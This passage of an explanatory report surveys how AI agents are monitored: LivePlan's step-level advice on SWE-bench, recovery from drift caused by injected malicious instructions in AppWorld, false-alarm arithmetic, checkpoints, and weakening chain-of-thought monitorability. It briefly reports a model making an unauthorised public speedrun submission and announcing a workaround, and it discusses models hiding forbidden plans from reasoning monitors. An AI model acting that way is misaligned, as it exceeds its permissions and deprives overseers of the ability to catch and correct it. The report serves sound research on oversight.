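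4. If a signal appears, LivePlan selects a standard message. If at least five steps have passed since the last tailored advice, a stronger model instead reads the problem and the recent steps and recommends what to do next.
5. After a serious signal, LivePlan rejects the action and gives the agent the advice. It does this at most five times in a row, so that the run can't stall forever. After a milder signal, it lets the action run and adds the advice to what the agent reads next.

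The seven-step limit comes from unmonitored runs, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed. Because these averages are close, the rule will interrupt some work that is going well.

The table shows the share of problems solved on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro. The two middle columns show versions of LivePlan, one without the advising model and one without the rules.

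| Agent's model | No monitor | Standard messages only | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

LivePlan raised success rates by 5 to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, the easier of the two benchmarks. The average gain across both was about 10 points, at an extra cost of $0.08 per problem. MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest of the three models, gained the least, and stronger models may gain even less.

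Early advice seems to matter. LivePlan solved 244 problems that the unmonitored agents had failed, and in every one of those runs its first advice came in the first third of the run. But in one failed run with advice every five steps, the agent had just found the faulty code when the advising model sent advice to keep looking. Five steps later the advice was to start editing, but the agent had already decided to stop.

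It is less clear how often bad advice ruins a run. On SWE-bench Pro, agents given advice every five steps failed 44 problems that unmonitored agents had solved, while agents using LivePlan failed 11. But the published figures imply that the unmonitored agents, when run a second time, also failed more than 40 of the problems they had solved, so chance may explain most of the 44 failures. LivePlan's 11 is surprisingly low by comparison, perhaps because its advice also kept runs that were already going well from going wrong. When the researchers counted only the problems on which two unmonitored runs had ended the same way, LivePlan's average lead over advice every five steps shrank from 3.7 points to 1.9.

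LivePlan's signals concern how an agent works, not what the user wants. An agent that finds the sales table, queries the wrong quarter, draws its charts and checks its sums has followed an orderly workflow and would trigger none of the rules. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a more direct comparison for runs that an agent repeats after a failure. It measures how far the meaning of each action is from the current goal, which combines the original request with guidance on what went wrong. A query for January would still closely match the goal "first-quarter report", even if the user meant other months, unless the request names them.

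### Tracing drift back to its start

Once a monitor detects a problem, a person or model has to decide how much of the run to keep. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Granite 3.3 2B, to do this alongside a larger agent. A separate detector must first supply a step at which the drift may have begun. The small model judges whether that step served the task, then checks earlier steps one at a time until it finds several acceptable ones in a row.

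For each step where the agent drifted, the model lists any changes the agent made to outside systems. It then looks up the documentation of the affected applications and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible ones. If the agent only read information, the system returns the conversation to a point before the drift, and the agent tries again. If the agent changed anything, the system stops and gives a person a report. It does not yet undo reversible changes itself.

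Restarting an agent from an earlier point isn't enough when the cause of the drift is still there. An agent misled by an email will find the same email in the mailbox on its second attempt. In such cases, the system also warns the restarted agent about the source.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks in AppWorld, which simulates applications such as email, music and payments. They caused the drift by inserting a malicious instruction that set the agent a different task. In tests with a one-off instruction, an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35.3% without interference, zero with it, and 27.5% when the trained Granite model helped. The untrained Granite model did not recover any tasks. In tests where the instruction stayed in the environment, the trained model brought GPT-4o back to 35.0%, but it brought the weaker GPT-4o-mini back to only 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without interference.

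These results cover attacks from outside, not ordinary drift or evasion by the model. A sudden switch to an unrelated task is probably much easier to trace than a report that gradually drifts off topic. The system also depends on the first detector, and the test doesn't show how well it would work if that detector often raised false alarms.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 1% of sound steps, independently each time, and every alarm stops the run. The chance that a sound run of 200 steps reaches the end is

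0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so the monitor stops about 87% of sound runs. Half of them stop by step 69. For a job that someone leaves running overnight, this could mean that the agent works for an hour and then waits until morning.

| False alarms per check | Sound runs stopped with 10 checks | With 30 checks | With 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 18% |
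| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |

To stop no more than 5% of sound 200-step runs, the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one step in 3,900, assuming false alarms are independent. In practice they probably cluster, because an unusual but legitimate job can trigger the same alarm repeatedly. At the same false-alarm rate, the monitor would then stop fewer sound runs, but it would stop each of them many times.

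Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches most of the bad runs. Suppose that 10 of every 100 runs go badly wrong and the monitor catches eight of them. If it checks each run 200 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, it also stops about 78 of the 90 sound runs. A user who has found nothing wrong after nine alarms in a row will probably let the run continue after the tenth without looking closely.

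Checking less often stops fewer sound runs, as the table shows, but gives a problem more time to spread. Another option is to check each alarm a second time. If the second check dismisses 90% of the false alarms, the false-alarm rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the monitor stops 18% of sound 200-step runs instead of 87%. If it also dismisses 10% of the real alarms, a monitor that caught 80% of problems now catches 72%. Today's models would do the second check imperfectly, given how often they reported mistakes in finished runs that had none. OpenAI made the first version of its July safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to cut unnecessary interruptions.

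### Graded responses and checkpoints

An alarm doesn't have to stop the run. LivePlan called on its advising model in 83 to 94% of the SWE-bench Pro runs, and success still rose because the usual response was a short message to the agent. Alarms this frequent would have been useless if each one had called in a person.

The rule for when to ask a question also applies to when to pause. Suppose an alarm has a 10% chance of being right and takes the user five minutes to review. If the agent is only about to read another table, the user loses almost nothing by letting it continue. If the agent is about to send the report to clients, and a wrong report would take three hours to fix, pausing saves an average of 18 minutes of repair, which is more than the five minutes of review.

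AgentTether applies a similar principle. Its threshold for an alarm is lowest for destructive actions and highest for actions that only gather information, and a language model must confirm the high-risk alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring for the company's internal models. In order, these are probes of a model's activations, a model that reviews the run, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a response by people. That system is designed to detect misaligned and unauthorised behaviour rather than drift, but any monitor has to limit how much it leaves for people to review.

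For the sales report, a user could set up three levels of response:

| What the monitor notices | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps repeating a query that fails | Suggest another approach and let the run continue |
| The dates in a query differ from those in the requirements file | Have the agent reread the file and correct or explain the dates before it uses the results |
| The agent is about to overwrite last quarter's figures | Block the action until the user approves it |

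Pausing a run takes waiting time as well as reviewing time. A 200-step run with a 1% false-alarm rate per step produces two false alarms on average, which take ten minutes to review at five minutes each. If the user checks messages only once an hour, the agent also waits about an hour in total. It could use that time to work on parts of the job that the alarm doesn't affect.

Checkpoints reduce the work lost when an error is detected late. If an agent goes wrong at step 70 and the monitor detects it at step 120, restoring a checkpoint from step 60 limits the loss to 60 steps. A checkpoint from step 100 would already contain the mistake, so the harness should keep several older ones.

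Each checkpoint has to cover the conversation as well as the files. If the harness restores only the files, the agent may continue as though its deleted work still existed. If it restores only the conversation, the agent may build on file changes it has no record of making. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves both together and lets the agent resume from an earlier point with information from its failed attempts. The paper reports higher success rates than the comparison methods across several models and harnesses.

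A checkpoint can't undo what a model has already sent outside the system. OpenAI quickly closed its model's public submission to the speedrun, but other participants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Actions like public submissions should be checked before the model takes them.

### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning has been one of the best sources of evidence for monitors. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that monitoring only actions and final outputs worked far worse than monitoring the reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor.

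By late 2026, visible reasoning was becoming a less complete guide to what models do. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI report that, in tests of leading models before release, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of how easily a model can be monitored through its written reasoning. One is how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, which improves as models get better at predicting text. The other is how well the model can control what its written reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on model-written text. OpenAI calls both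 measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable.

A model's control over its reasoning matters mainly because the model could use it to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. The model in OpenAI's July account announced its workaround, so catching it is little evidence that a monitor would catch a model that keeps quiet. LivePlan's results provide no evidence about this kind of evasion, since its agents had no reason to avoid the rules.

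Ordinary drift can also leave no trace in an agent's written reasoning. An agent may settle on calendar quarters without writing down that choice, and a monitor that searches its reasoning for assumptions will miss it. The user can still have the monitor compare the dates in each query with the requirements file, and compare the files with a saved version, because neither check depends on what the model writes about its own thinking.
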